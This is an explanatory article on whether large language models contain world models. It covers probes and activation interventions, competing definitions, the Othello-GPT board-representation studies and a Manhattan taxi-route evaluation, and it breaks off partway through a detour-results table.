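# World models inside large language models: what has been explained and what has not

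## What can be seen inside a language model, and what counts as a world model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. The training uses only text, but the text describes people, places, games and machines, and researchers disagree about whether a network that predicts it well has thereby learned a model of those things. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number in it, but inspecting the numbers has mostly not settled the disagreement so far.

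### From text to a prediction

LLMs are typically transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Given the input "The capital of France is", software first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a vector, a long list of numbers that also carries information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through the layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions, so the vector at "is" can receive information from the vector at "France". A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. The attention heads and the feed-forward network both add their results to the existing vector. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner (2024) compare each position's vector to a memory that the components read from and write to in Part II of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. After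 the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, ideally with "Paris" near the top. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, also called parameters, determine what the network computes and stay the same from one prompt to the next. There are billions of them, sometimes trillions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that nobody knows how to choose good values in advance, so developers start from random ones. The network then guesses the next word trillions of times, and after each guess an algorithm nudges the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. Activations are the numbers the network produces while processing a particular input, so they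 change with every prompt.

A neuron is a single unit of the network, with one activation value at each token position. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Sometimes a single neuron stands for a concept. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei recalls a "car detector" neuron in an image network, which combined signals from wheel detectors in earlier layers with other visual evidence. Anthropic researchers found that most neurons in language models responded to a jumble of unrelated words. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and began to look for combinations of neurons instead. One feature they found this way stood for genres of music that express discontent. They found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3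 Sonnet, and Amodei suspects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

### Three meanings of "opaque"

People call language models opaque for at least three reasons, which need different remedies.

A company can withhold a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Part I of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls analyzing the activations of such closed models "outright impossible". The obstacle is legal and commercial, and publishing the weights would remove it.

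The numbers inside a model may also be available but unlabelled. In ordinary software, a person wrote each function for a purpose. Amodei gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. An LLM's developers choose its architecture, data and training algorithm, but the mechanism that makes it summarise a financial document one way rather than another forms during training. Amodei therefore describes these systems as grown more than built, and says that looking inside one reveals "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

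Amodei probably overstates the case when he calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and Amodei's own footnote lists economies and snowflakes among the things that people understand in principle but not in detail. Oddly, though, the makers of an LLM have a complete numerical record of its mechanism and still cannot explain what it does.

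The most worrying possibility is that the computation has no short description, so that even perfect labels would leave an account too long for a person to follow. Millière and Buckner note that one could in principle write an LLM out as a single giant mathematical function, but that this wouldn't explain why it gave a particular answer. Some findings hint that there is no short description. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers have found models following different procedures for trivial variations of the same task. They have also found separate clusters of components that do the same job, and components that take over the work of a part that researchers had switched off. These findings don't prove that no short description exists, since it may be that nobody has found the right vocabulary yet.

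### Probes and interventions

Researchers mainly use two tools to label activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a model's activations. An intervention is a change to activations or weights, made to test whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

Jacob Andreas (2024), in the recorded talk *Language Models as World Models*, gives a small example of each. The texts describe beakers of coloured liquid and then give instructions, such as pouring one beaker into another, mixing, or emptying the third, without stating what each beaker holds at the end. Andreas and colleagues ran the texts through a language model with its weights frozen. They then trained a probe, consisting of a single matrix, to classify statements such as "the second beaker is empty" as true or false from the model's activations. They kept the probe simple because a powerful classifier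 might compute the answer itself, and its accuracy would then reveal nothing about the language model.

The probe recovered the exact state of about 75% of the beakers, only modestly better than the 63% achieved by assuming that no beaker ever changes. Probing a network with random, untrained weights did no better than simple guessing of this kind, so the extra accuracy came from something the trained model had computed.

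For the intervention, they took one text that left the first beaker empty and another that left the second one empty. They combined the first beaker's activations from the first run with the second beaker's activations from the second, a combination that neither text had produced. The model's next instructions then fitted a world with both beakers empty much more often than they fitted either original text. Researchers use the same method, called activation patching, to study facts. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher stores the activations from "The capital of France is", then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one component's activations with the stored ones. If the output changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carried information the model was using.

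A probe alone cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. The same can happen in a network, because later layers may read only part of a vector while the probe reads all of it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) probed only trials that the model had answered wrongly. In one condition, the probe still found the right answer in the final layer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. Careful probing papers therefore limit their conclusions. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), for instance, treats probe accuracy as a measure of what an observer can decode and makes no causal claims.

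Failed experiments are also hard to interpret. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports probes that did not train reliably, and warns against concluding from this that the information was missing. Similarly, disabling a component may leave the output unchanged because other components take over, even though the disabled one normally performs the computation. Conversely, a large enough disturbance changes the output of any network, so a change supports a hypothesis only if it is the particular change the hypothesis predicts.

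Millière and Buckner add a condition from the philosophy of representation, that a pattern that represents something should also be able to misrepresent it. Andreas gives an example from GPT-J, an older open model. A probe on the name "Anita" returned "nurse" whatever else the biography contained, and the model then made the same mistake in its output. This shared error is better evidence of representation than another correct answer would have been.

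### Competing definitions of "world model"

The idea of a world model is much older than LLMs. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and tries out actions on it before taking them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* retells this history. Several fields now use the term, but *World Models*, a June 2026 survey, found no universally accepted definition. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* collects the four definitions in common use.

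Part I of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that machine learning researchers commonly use "world model" to mean "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world". Read strictly, this definition requires something that can be run forward, as Craik's model can.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, instead count representations as a world model if they preserve the causal structure of the environment to the extent the system's tasks require. They trained small transformers to solve mazes given as lists of connections, and found internal features for individual connections. Altering one of these features could make the model trace a path as though the maze were different.

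*From task structures to world models* (Yildirim and Paul, 2023) describes a world model as a causal abstraction that keeps the structure of real things and processes in a form efficient enough to use. It contrasts the "worldly" knowledge that such a model supports with "instrumental" knowledge, the ability to do tasks well by whatever means. In its example, the 2023 version of GPT-4 was asked whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and chose the ball on the box ten times out of ten. When "sphere" and "cube" replaced "ball" and "box", it gave the opposite answer eight times out of ten, although the physics was the same. Current models are far stronger, but the example still explains the distinction well.

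Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, has the most exact definition. There a world model is a next-state predictor. *From Tokens to States* (2026) writes it as a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a starting distribution $\rho_0$ and a transition function

$$T: S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(S)$$

which takes the current state and an action and returns a probability for each possible next state. An agent can plan by applying $T$ repeatedly before it acts. The same paper shows that every LLM fits this format if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the transition simply appends it. That is correct, and it also shows how little the format guarantees, because the "world" in question is only the text. The dispute about LLMs concerns the world that the text describes.

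Experimenters need something they can check. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, offer a minimal version. Let $w$ be the true state of the domain, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into input data, and $f_1$ the network up to some layer. The network contains a world model if there is a simple function $g$, such as a linear probe, for which

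$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the world that a person could understand. In practice the equality holds only approximately.

This alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could extract the description from the raw input. It counts as emergent only if the output required by the task does not already contain the description. It counts as causal if it determines some aspect of what the network produces. Their example is a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues do not require any ability to simulate actions, and they expect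 that a world model in a general-purpose system will at best be local, meaning valid for only some inputs.

They also refuse to infer a world model from accuracy, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe positions perfectly from a stored list of move sequences. The main rival explanation of LLMs' success also does without a world model. It holds that LLMs use a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that together give mostly correct answers without one general procedure. According to Quanta Magazine, today's systems appear to have these heuristics instead of world models. Li and colleagues leave room for both in the same network. That seems the safer starting point, since a mixture would produce an approximate match between probe and world.

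### Look-up table, map, orrery, simulator

Much of the disagreement over definitions goes away if being a model is a matter of degree. Andreas ranks models by the questions they let a user answer, using the solar system as an example. One such model is the orrery, a mechanical model whose planets move along their orbits when someone turns a crank.

| Model | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
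|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Which planet is largest? (if someone stored the answer) | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? (if nobody did) |
| Map | How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Given an eclipse today, when is the next one? |
| Orrery | Given an eclipse today, when is the next one? | What would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places? |
| Gravitational simulator | What would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places? | What is the atmosphere of Mars made of? |

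Each step up takes more work to build and set up. The amount of work left to the user also matters. With a map, for example, the user has to measure the distances. In August 2024 Andreas placed LLMs between maps and orreries during ordinary text generation, and higher when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. Models now routinely do both, so the lower placement describes the network alone better than it describes a current product.

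### Four tests

Four questions apply to any claimed world model. Can a probe read out the state, meaning the condition of the domain at a given moment? Does changing the represented state change the output accordingly? Does the model respond the same way when different routes lead to the same state? Does the representation carry over to new tasks? Answering the first two requires access to the model's activations. Outsiders can test the last two on a closed model with prompts alone, but the results show only how the model behaves, and the mechanism remains a guess.

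As the beaker example showed, researchers need to compare the read-out with guessing, with a read-out from an untrained network and, following Li and colleagues, with one from the raw input. They also need to predict the intervention's effect, and the best predictions concern states that no ordinary input would have produced.

The tic-tac-toe list fails on coherence. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, with the same legal moves, but the list stores each order separately and nothing forces the entries to agree. Editing a language model can expose the same weakness. Andreas describes a change to GPT-J's activations for Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, that made the model write about him as an executive at Apple. The edit did not change the representation of Google, so the model would still name Pichai if asked who runs Google. Andreas compares this to cutting a piece out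 of a map, pasting it somewhere else and expecting the rest to adjust.

A system can carry over to new tasks by using a map it already has or by making a new one, and *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) separates these abilities with a thought experiment. Two systems hold the same correct map of six places and use the same procedure to find routes, so they agree on every question about that network, including new ones. Both then receive a full report of which places are connected in a different network. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps the old one. No test on the original network could have distinguished them. A model that answers new questions about a familiar domain therefore shows that it can use a map, but testing whether it can make one requires a separate experiment in an unfamiliar domain.

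## Othello-GPT: a board found inside a network trained on move lists

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that continues lists of moves from the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues built it for *Emergent World Representations* (2022) to see whether a network trained only on lists of moves would form a representation of the board. A board game suits the question because a short program can work out the exact state of the board after any list of moves, which nobody can do for the world that ordinary text describes.

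It is easy to confuse how Othello-GPT represents the board with how it works out the board's state. Researchers have found, roughly, that the network has a single tidy representation of the board but fills it in using thousands of narrow rules.

### The game and the network

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A player without a legal move passes, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

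A filled square stays filled, so the move list shows directly which squares hold discs. The colours are much harder to work out because a disc can flip many times. Whether it flips on a given move depends on the colours of its neighbours, which depend on earlier flips.

Othello-GPT has 8 layers and about 25 million weights. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and nothing in the input shows which squares are next to each other. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to predict legal moves rather than good ones. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

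Memorised games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy after deleting every game that began with one opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

### Reading the board, and the objection to strong probes

Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A non-linear probe, a small neural network with two layers, misclassified only 1.7% of squares using activations after the seventh layer of Othello-GPT.

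A probe this strong may compute the answer itself, which is why Andreas and colleagues kept their beaker probe simple. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board from a network that only kept a record of the moves. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, which are built so that only the probe could learn them. A trustworthy probe does well on the real task and badly on the control.

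Li and colleagues partly ruled out the possibility that their non-linear probe was computing the board itself from stored moves. On the untrained network, the probe misclassified about 25% of squares, hardly better than the linear one, so it couldn't compute the board from just any encoding of the moves. But a trained network might still store the moves in a form from which the probe could compute the board more easily, without working out the board itself.

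Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the problem by relabelling each disc as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached about 99.5% accuracy in the last layers.

The change matters because the players alternate. A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" one move later. To decide whether a disc is black, a probe must therefore combine two facts, who owns the disc and whose turn it is:

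$$\text{black} = (\text{mine and Black to move}) \text{ or } (\text{yours and White to move})$$

This is an exclusive-or, which no linear classifier can compute from the two facts separately. So the objection to strong probes was partly right here. The non-linear probe was doing some of the computation itself, but apparently only the translation from "mine" and "yours" into colours.

A high score can still mislead if much of the answer is obvious from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how well the board can be predicted from which player placed each disc, ignoring all flips. This shortcut gets about 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe scored 74% in the same comparison, so it gave no evidence that the network computes flips. The corresponding shortcut for "mine" and "yours" gets 81%, and the linear probe scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the shortcut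 and a perfect score. The 2025 definition requires this comparison with the raw input, and the "mine/yours" result passes it comfortably.

These probe results favour one compact model, at least as a description of what the network stores. They don't show how the network arrives at that model or whether it uses it.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses its board representation to predict moves, Li and colleagues edited that representation. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network relies on this representation, its predictions should fit the edited board. The researchers took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then added the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves missed.

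In 1,000 positions that legal play could reach, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In 1,000 positions that no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more impressive because the network could not have learned suitable responses to these boards from examples.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with much simpler edits. If $x$ is the activation vector and $d$ is the direction their probe associates with, say, "this square is mine", the edit is just

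$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. They applied it at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing one left 0.02, against about 2.7 without an edit. Changing one square's code thus changed the predictions for whichever moves depended on that square, as one would expect if the network consults a shared board.

A successful intervention is not enough on its own to show that a network contains the hypothesised representation. Researchers often search for a function, called an alignment map, that translates activations into a hypothesised variable, and then test it by editing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently complex maps can achieve a near-perfect match even with networks that cannot do the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps can also go wrong, by linking causally unrelated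 features that together imitate the variable. The evidence for Othello-GPT looks stronger than in these cases, because edits with a single vector per square have the predicted effect and edits also work on impossible boards.

The network may also use more than the board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first gave the complete correct board and which first gave the correct legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this grew more common as the game went on. Simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when most squares are full and an empty one is quite likely to be legal. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways to compute the legal moves, or that it produces a rough answer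 in early layers and uses the board to refine it in later ones.

### One rule at work

A person following a game updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it has only 8 layers and a game can last 60 moves. When it processes move 21, a given layer can use what lower layers computed at move 20, but not the finished board from the top of the network, so it has to work out the colours of the discs in some other way.

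Empty squares are easy to identify. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer pass along information about which squares players have used. After this single step, a probe could separate empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy.

In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers proposed that the network works out the colours by combining many local rules, each often but not always right. Their clearest example is neuron 421 in layer 1, counting layers from zero. Singh, Wen and colleagues describe its rule in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is the same label as "yours" and refers to the opponent of the player who moves next.

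Letters label the rows from the top and numbers label the columns from the left, so A4, B4, C4 and D4 run down one column. White starts on D4 and E5, and Black on D5 and E4. Suppose the game begins C4, C5, D6, E3, B4, and White now plays A4. In the diagram, X is a black disc, O is a white disc, and the three rows below E are empty.

```
     Before A4                 After A4
   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8          1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
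A  . . . . . . . .       A  . . . O . . . .
B  . . . X . . . .       B  . . . O . . . .
C  . . . X X . . .       C  . . . O X . . .
D  . . . O X X . .       D  . . . O X X . .
E  . . O O O . . .       E  . . O O O . . .
```

White's new disc traps B4 and C4 against the white disc on D4, so both flip to white. Black moves next, so white discs are "theirs". The rule is therefore right about B4, C4 and D4 without checking their colours. The neuron doesn't need to check that D4 is occupied either, because D4 is one of the central squares, which are full from the start.

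Now suppose the game goes C4, C5, D6, C3, B4, C6, B5, E6, C2, and White again plays A4.

```
     Before A4                 After A4
   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8          1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
A  . . . . . . . .       A  . . . O . . . .
B  . . . X X . . .       B  . . . X O . . .
C  . X X X X O . .       C  . X X X X O . .
D  . . . X O O . .       D  . . . X O O . .
E  . . . X O O . .       E  . . . X O O . .
```

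This time the move is legal because it traps B5 diagonally against the white disc on C6. Column 4 has no white disc at the far end, so nothing in it flips. B4, C4 and D4 stay black, which makes them "mine" for Black. The rule's conditions still hold, so it wrongly pushes all three squares away from "mine".

Other neurons can outweigh it. Because the board code is linear, the score for "B4 is theirs" is the sum of what each component has added in that direction, so several correct contributions can outweigh a wrong one. In this game, for instance, Black's move to C2 had just turned C4 black, which is evidence against the rule's conclusion. Both games are made-up illustrations, but the 2024 researchers observed the same kind of error in the network. When the neuron fired although B4 or C4 was "mine", the network didn't get those squares right until later layers. Across many games, they saw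 the scores for squares rise and fall through the early layers, as one would expect from a running sum of evidence for and against each state.

The rule also applies at only one place, so this neuron does nothing for the same pattern one column to the right, where a person who understands captures could still apply the idea. The second half of the task, getting from the board to legal moves, looked similar. A move can be made legal by any of 1,036 line patterns, and the researchers found neurons in the later layers that each responded almost perfectly to a few patterns for a single square. Together, these neurons covered about three quarters of the patterns.

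This evidence suggests that the network uses many rules rather than one general procedure. The 2024 group called this "bag of heuristics" their best guess, but they could not rule out a shorter algorithm running alongside the rules.

### Later evidence on both sides

A single neuron is weak evidence, so Singh and colleagues automated the search in November 2025. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron would respond. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves well when the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

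They also tested individual rules. A square may be legal because of a diagonal in one game and because of a row in another. If a neuron handles the diagonal, switching it off should affect the prediction only in the first game. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, switching off the neurons for one line pushed the square's probability below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases when that line made the square legal, and in 8% when a different line did. This is good evidence that the rules are local and match their descriptions. But in most cases the square kept at least a tenth of its original probability with the relevant neurons off, so the trees miss some of the mechanism.

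In the same paper, Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps more than one copy of the board. They trained a linear probe on activations after layer 5, and it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then deleted the directions it used and trained a new probe on what was left, which did no better than chance, at 33%. The network seems to have only one linear code for the board at that point, and the many rules all write to it. This test would not have detected a second copy in a non-linear form.

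That single code may be more orderly than the probes suggest. Three labels for each of 64 squares give 192 separate directions, and nothing in an ordinary linear probe relates "A4 is mine" to "A5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe with one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label. It turns the activations into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination as

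$$\text{score}(s, c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c$$

This probe also reached 99%, with a little over half as many parameters as the 192 separate directions. The square vectors partly reproduced the layout of the board. For a typical square, about 60% of the nearest vectors belonged to its neighbours on the board, far more than in control probes trained on artificial data. Edits with the new probe worked about as well as the old ones.

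This favours a compact representation, but not a compact procedure. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself performs such multiplications or uses separate square and label vectors.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) looked for sharing by training a network on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. The same list of moves can therefore lead to two different boards. A probe for one game worked almost as well as the right probe for editing the other game's board. It should have been useless if the network had kept a separate model for each game. A small circuit in the middle layers determined which game's rules the predictions followed. Steering this circuit in ambiguous positions almost eliminated predictions of moves that were legal only in ordinary Othello. This is the best evidence so far for economy in Othello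 networks, although it concerns how the games share a board and does not explain how the network computes either board.

In the most recent study, *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) distinguished three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, and playing a move that only the opponent could make. When they inserted illegal moves into games, a linear probe on the network's activations could tell them from legal ones with 89% accuracy. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next and treats unusually short steps as suspicious. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, which is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

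Neither detector shows whether the network uses one model or many rules, because either could leave traces of an illegal move, and Cao and colleagues made no interventions. Their self-play result is more suggestive. They had the network play whole games against itself, drawing each move at random from its predicted probabilities, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move, or roughly one illegal move in 500. This test is harsher than checking the top prediction, since an illegal move with even a small probability will sometimes be drawn. Still, an exact procedure for the rules would never produce an illegal move, whereas a vote among approximate rules would be expected to produce one occasionally.

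### What nobody has explained yet

Researchers can now read the board, edit it and say what many individual neurons do. They still can't write down the full computation that turns a list of moves into the colours of the discs. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit a short decision tree. Some may follow longer rules, since the trees were limited to four tests in a row, but others probably do something different. Singh and colleagues cite work by Jim Maar, who found circuits that carry changes of ownership across many moves and don't look like local rules. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and that editing this changes its predictions. It is unknown how these parts work together with the voting neurons.

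It is also unclear why the probes become less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network tracks the board less because it has an easier way to predict moves, or learned the easier way because it tracks the board poorly at that stage.

It isn't clear why the network forms a board representation. It may compute features at one move because they will help it predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello network with a "myopic" one, whose training doesn't reward computation at one position for helping later predictions. The myopic network represented the board much less well. But it also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so its poor board representation could be the result of the network being worse overall. According to the paper, more experiments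 are needed before drawing firm conclusions.

### Why an LLM may be different

The architecture is probably not the obstacle. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded that all of them came to represent the board. But these models learned from Othello games, so the experiment doesn't show what the same architectures learn about the world from ordinary text.

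Othello makes it much easier for researchers to know what to look for, because they can label every square in millions of positions. Even so, Li and colleagues missed the linear code because they chose the wrong labels. Nobody has a list of the variables an LLM should track when it reads a novel or a legal contract, let alone the right viewpoint from which to label them.

The training data was also unusually well suited to learning a world model. Random play covers a wide range of positions, every move is legal, and the moves fully determine the board. Text omits most of the state of the world it describes, contains mistakes and lies, and follows many systems of rules at once. Chawla and colleagues tested only two. Predicting Othello moves also depends constantly on the state of the board, whereas much of a sentence can be predicted from grammar and stock phrases.

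Li and colleagues also trained a second network on about 110,000 games from human championships, and it did worse. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best non-linear probe misread 9.4% of its squares. Later tests by Keyon Vafa and others, as summarised by Cao and colleagues, found that such a network can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The championship set was both far smaller and more selective, so it's hard to say which difference caused the worse results. Human games are still closer than random ones to the text that LLMs learn from, because people choose both their moves and their words for a purpose.

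## Taxi routes in Manhattan: correct directions from an incoherent map

A street map is a good test case for world models because anyone can see the errors in a wrong one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan and tested whether the models had recovered the street map. The models did very well on the usual measures but badly on stricter ones that compare how a model continues different routes to the same corner. In September 2026, however, researchers looked inside one of these models and found an accurate map, so part of the original result now needs a different explanation.

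### From taxi rides to lists of turns

The true map in these experiments has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each street is labeled with one of eight compass directions. A training example lists the origin, the destination, the turns in order (such as "N NW NE E") and a token that marks the end of the ride. It contains no coordinates or picture of the map.

New York's taxi records give only the start and end of each ride, so Vafa and colleagues generated routes in three ways and trained a separate model on each set. The first set contains the shortest path for each ride, about 3 million routes in total. The second contains about 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, recalculated 50 times with artificial traffic delays. The third contains about 91 million random walks through the city, generated without the taxi records.

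For pairs of origin and destination that were not in the training data, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

### Why legal moves prove little

Researchers often judge game-playing models by how often the top prediction is a legal move, as they did with Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully recovered the rules if the next tokens it allows are always exactly the legal ones. But a model can score almost perfectly on this test and still be far from recovering the rules.

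Their example is "cumulative Connect-4", in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is illegal only when its column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board, but all its predictions are legal until a column fills up. With 1,000 rows, it predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states.

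Checking only the next move can miss differences between boards that show up in longer sequences. Suppose the first column has room for 10 more discs on one board and 20 on another. The same next moves are legal on both, but only the second board allows 11 consecutive discs in that column.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, generalizes this idea. It concerns systems with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from a given state to exactly one next state. Two states count as different only if some sequence of actions is legal from one and illegal from the other. Researchers can therefore test whether a model tracks states by comparing the continuations it allows, without looking at its activations.

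### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In both, a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token a probability above 1%.

The compression test uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state, which for taxis means the same intersection and the same destination. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first sequence and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all 30 and 0 otherwise. Compression precision is the average score across pairs.

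The distinction test uses two sequences, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead to different states. Let $B$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after $s_1$ but illegal after $s_2$. Let $B_m$ be the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after $s_1$ but rejects after $s_2$. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{members of } B \text{ that the model accepts after } s_1 \text{ and rejects after } s_2}{\text{all members of } B}$$

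$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{members of } B_m \text{ that are legal after } s_1 \text{ and illegal after } s_2}{\text{all members of } B_m}$$

A tiny version of cumulative Connect-4 is enough to work through both tests. It has a left column (L) and a right column (R), each of which holds up to two discs.

The openings LR and RL both put one disc in each column, so the game can finish with either LR or RL. If the model accepts both finishes after the opening LR, but only the finish RL after the opening RL, the pair of openings fails the compression test.

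The openings L and R lead to different boards, although both columns are still open on each. Three shortest continuations, RR, LRR and RLR, are legal after L but illegal after R, where each would put a third disc in the right column. Suppose the model accepts RR only after L, but accepts the other two after both openings. Its recall is 1/3. Suppose it also accepts LL after L and rejects it after R, which is the wrong way round. Only one of its two distinctions is correct, so its precision is 1/2.

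Neither test is enough alone. The model that gives every column the same probability never treats two openings differently, so its compression is perfect but its distinction recall is zero.

### The taxi models' scores

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location found by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
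| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two columns suggest that all three models track the taxi's position on a good map, but the other three suggest that the shortest-path models do not. The random-walk model is harder to judge because it tells different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it treats two routes to the same state differently. These differences appear only in longer continuations. When Vafa and colleagues compared just the next turn, the random-walk model's compression score was 100%.

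The scores also depend on the 1% threshold, which is somewhat arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.01%, the random-walk model's compression rises to 0.79 and its distinction recall is still 0.97. With a threshold of 0.0001%, compression reaches 0.99 but recall falls to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold. That is convincing for the two shortest-path models, whose recall never exceeds 0.34, but the random-walk model's scores at 0.01% look more like those of a good map with some faults.

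### Impossible streets and detours

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues drew the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm follows real streets for as long as it can. When a model makes an illegal turn, the algorithm adds a new street in that direction, choosing the one that lets it follow the longest stretch of the remaining route. It can add only a few streets at each intersection, none longer than a set maximum.

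They applied this to 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. The resulting map had streets that passed over other streets, and streets whose labels contradicted their direction, such as a "northwest" street that heads east. As a control, they randomly changed turns in correct routes to match the model's error rate. The map built from these routes looked much closer to the real Manhattan, so occasional random slips can't explain the model's map. The control doesn't rule out that the model has the right map but loses track of the taxi's position, in which case its later turns would fit some other part of the city.

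Vafa and colleagues also tested the models with detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
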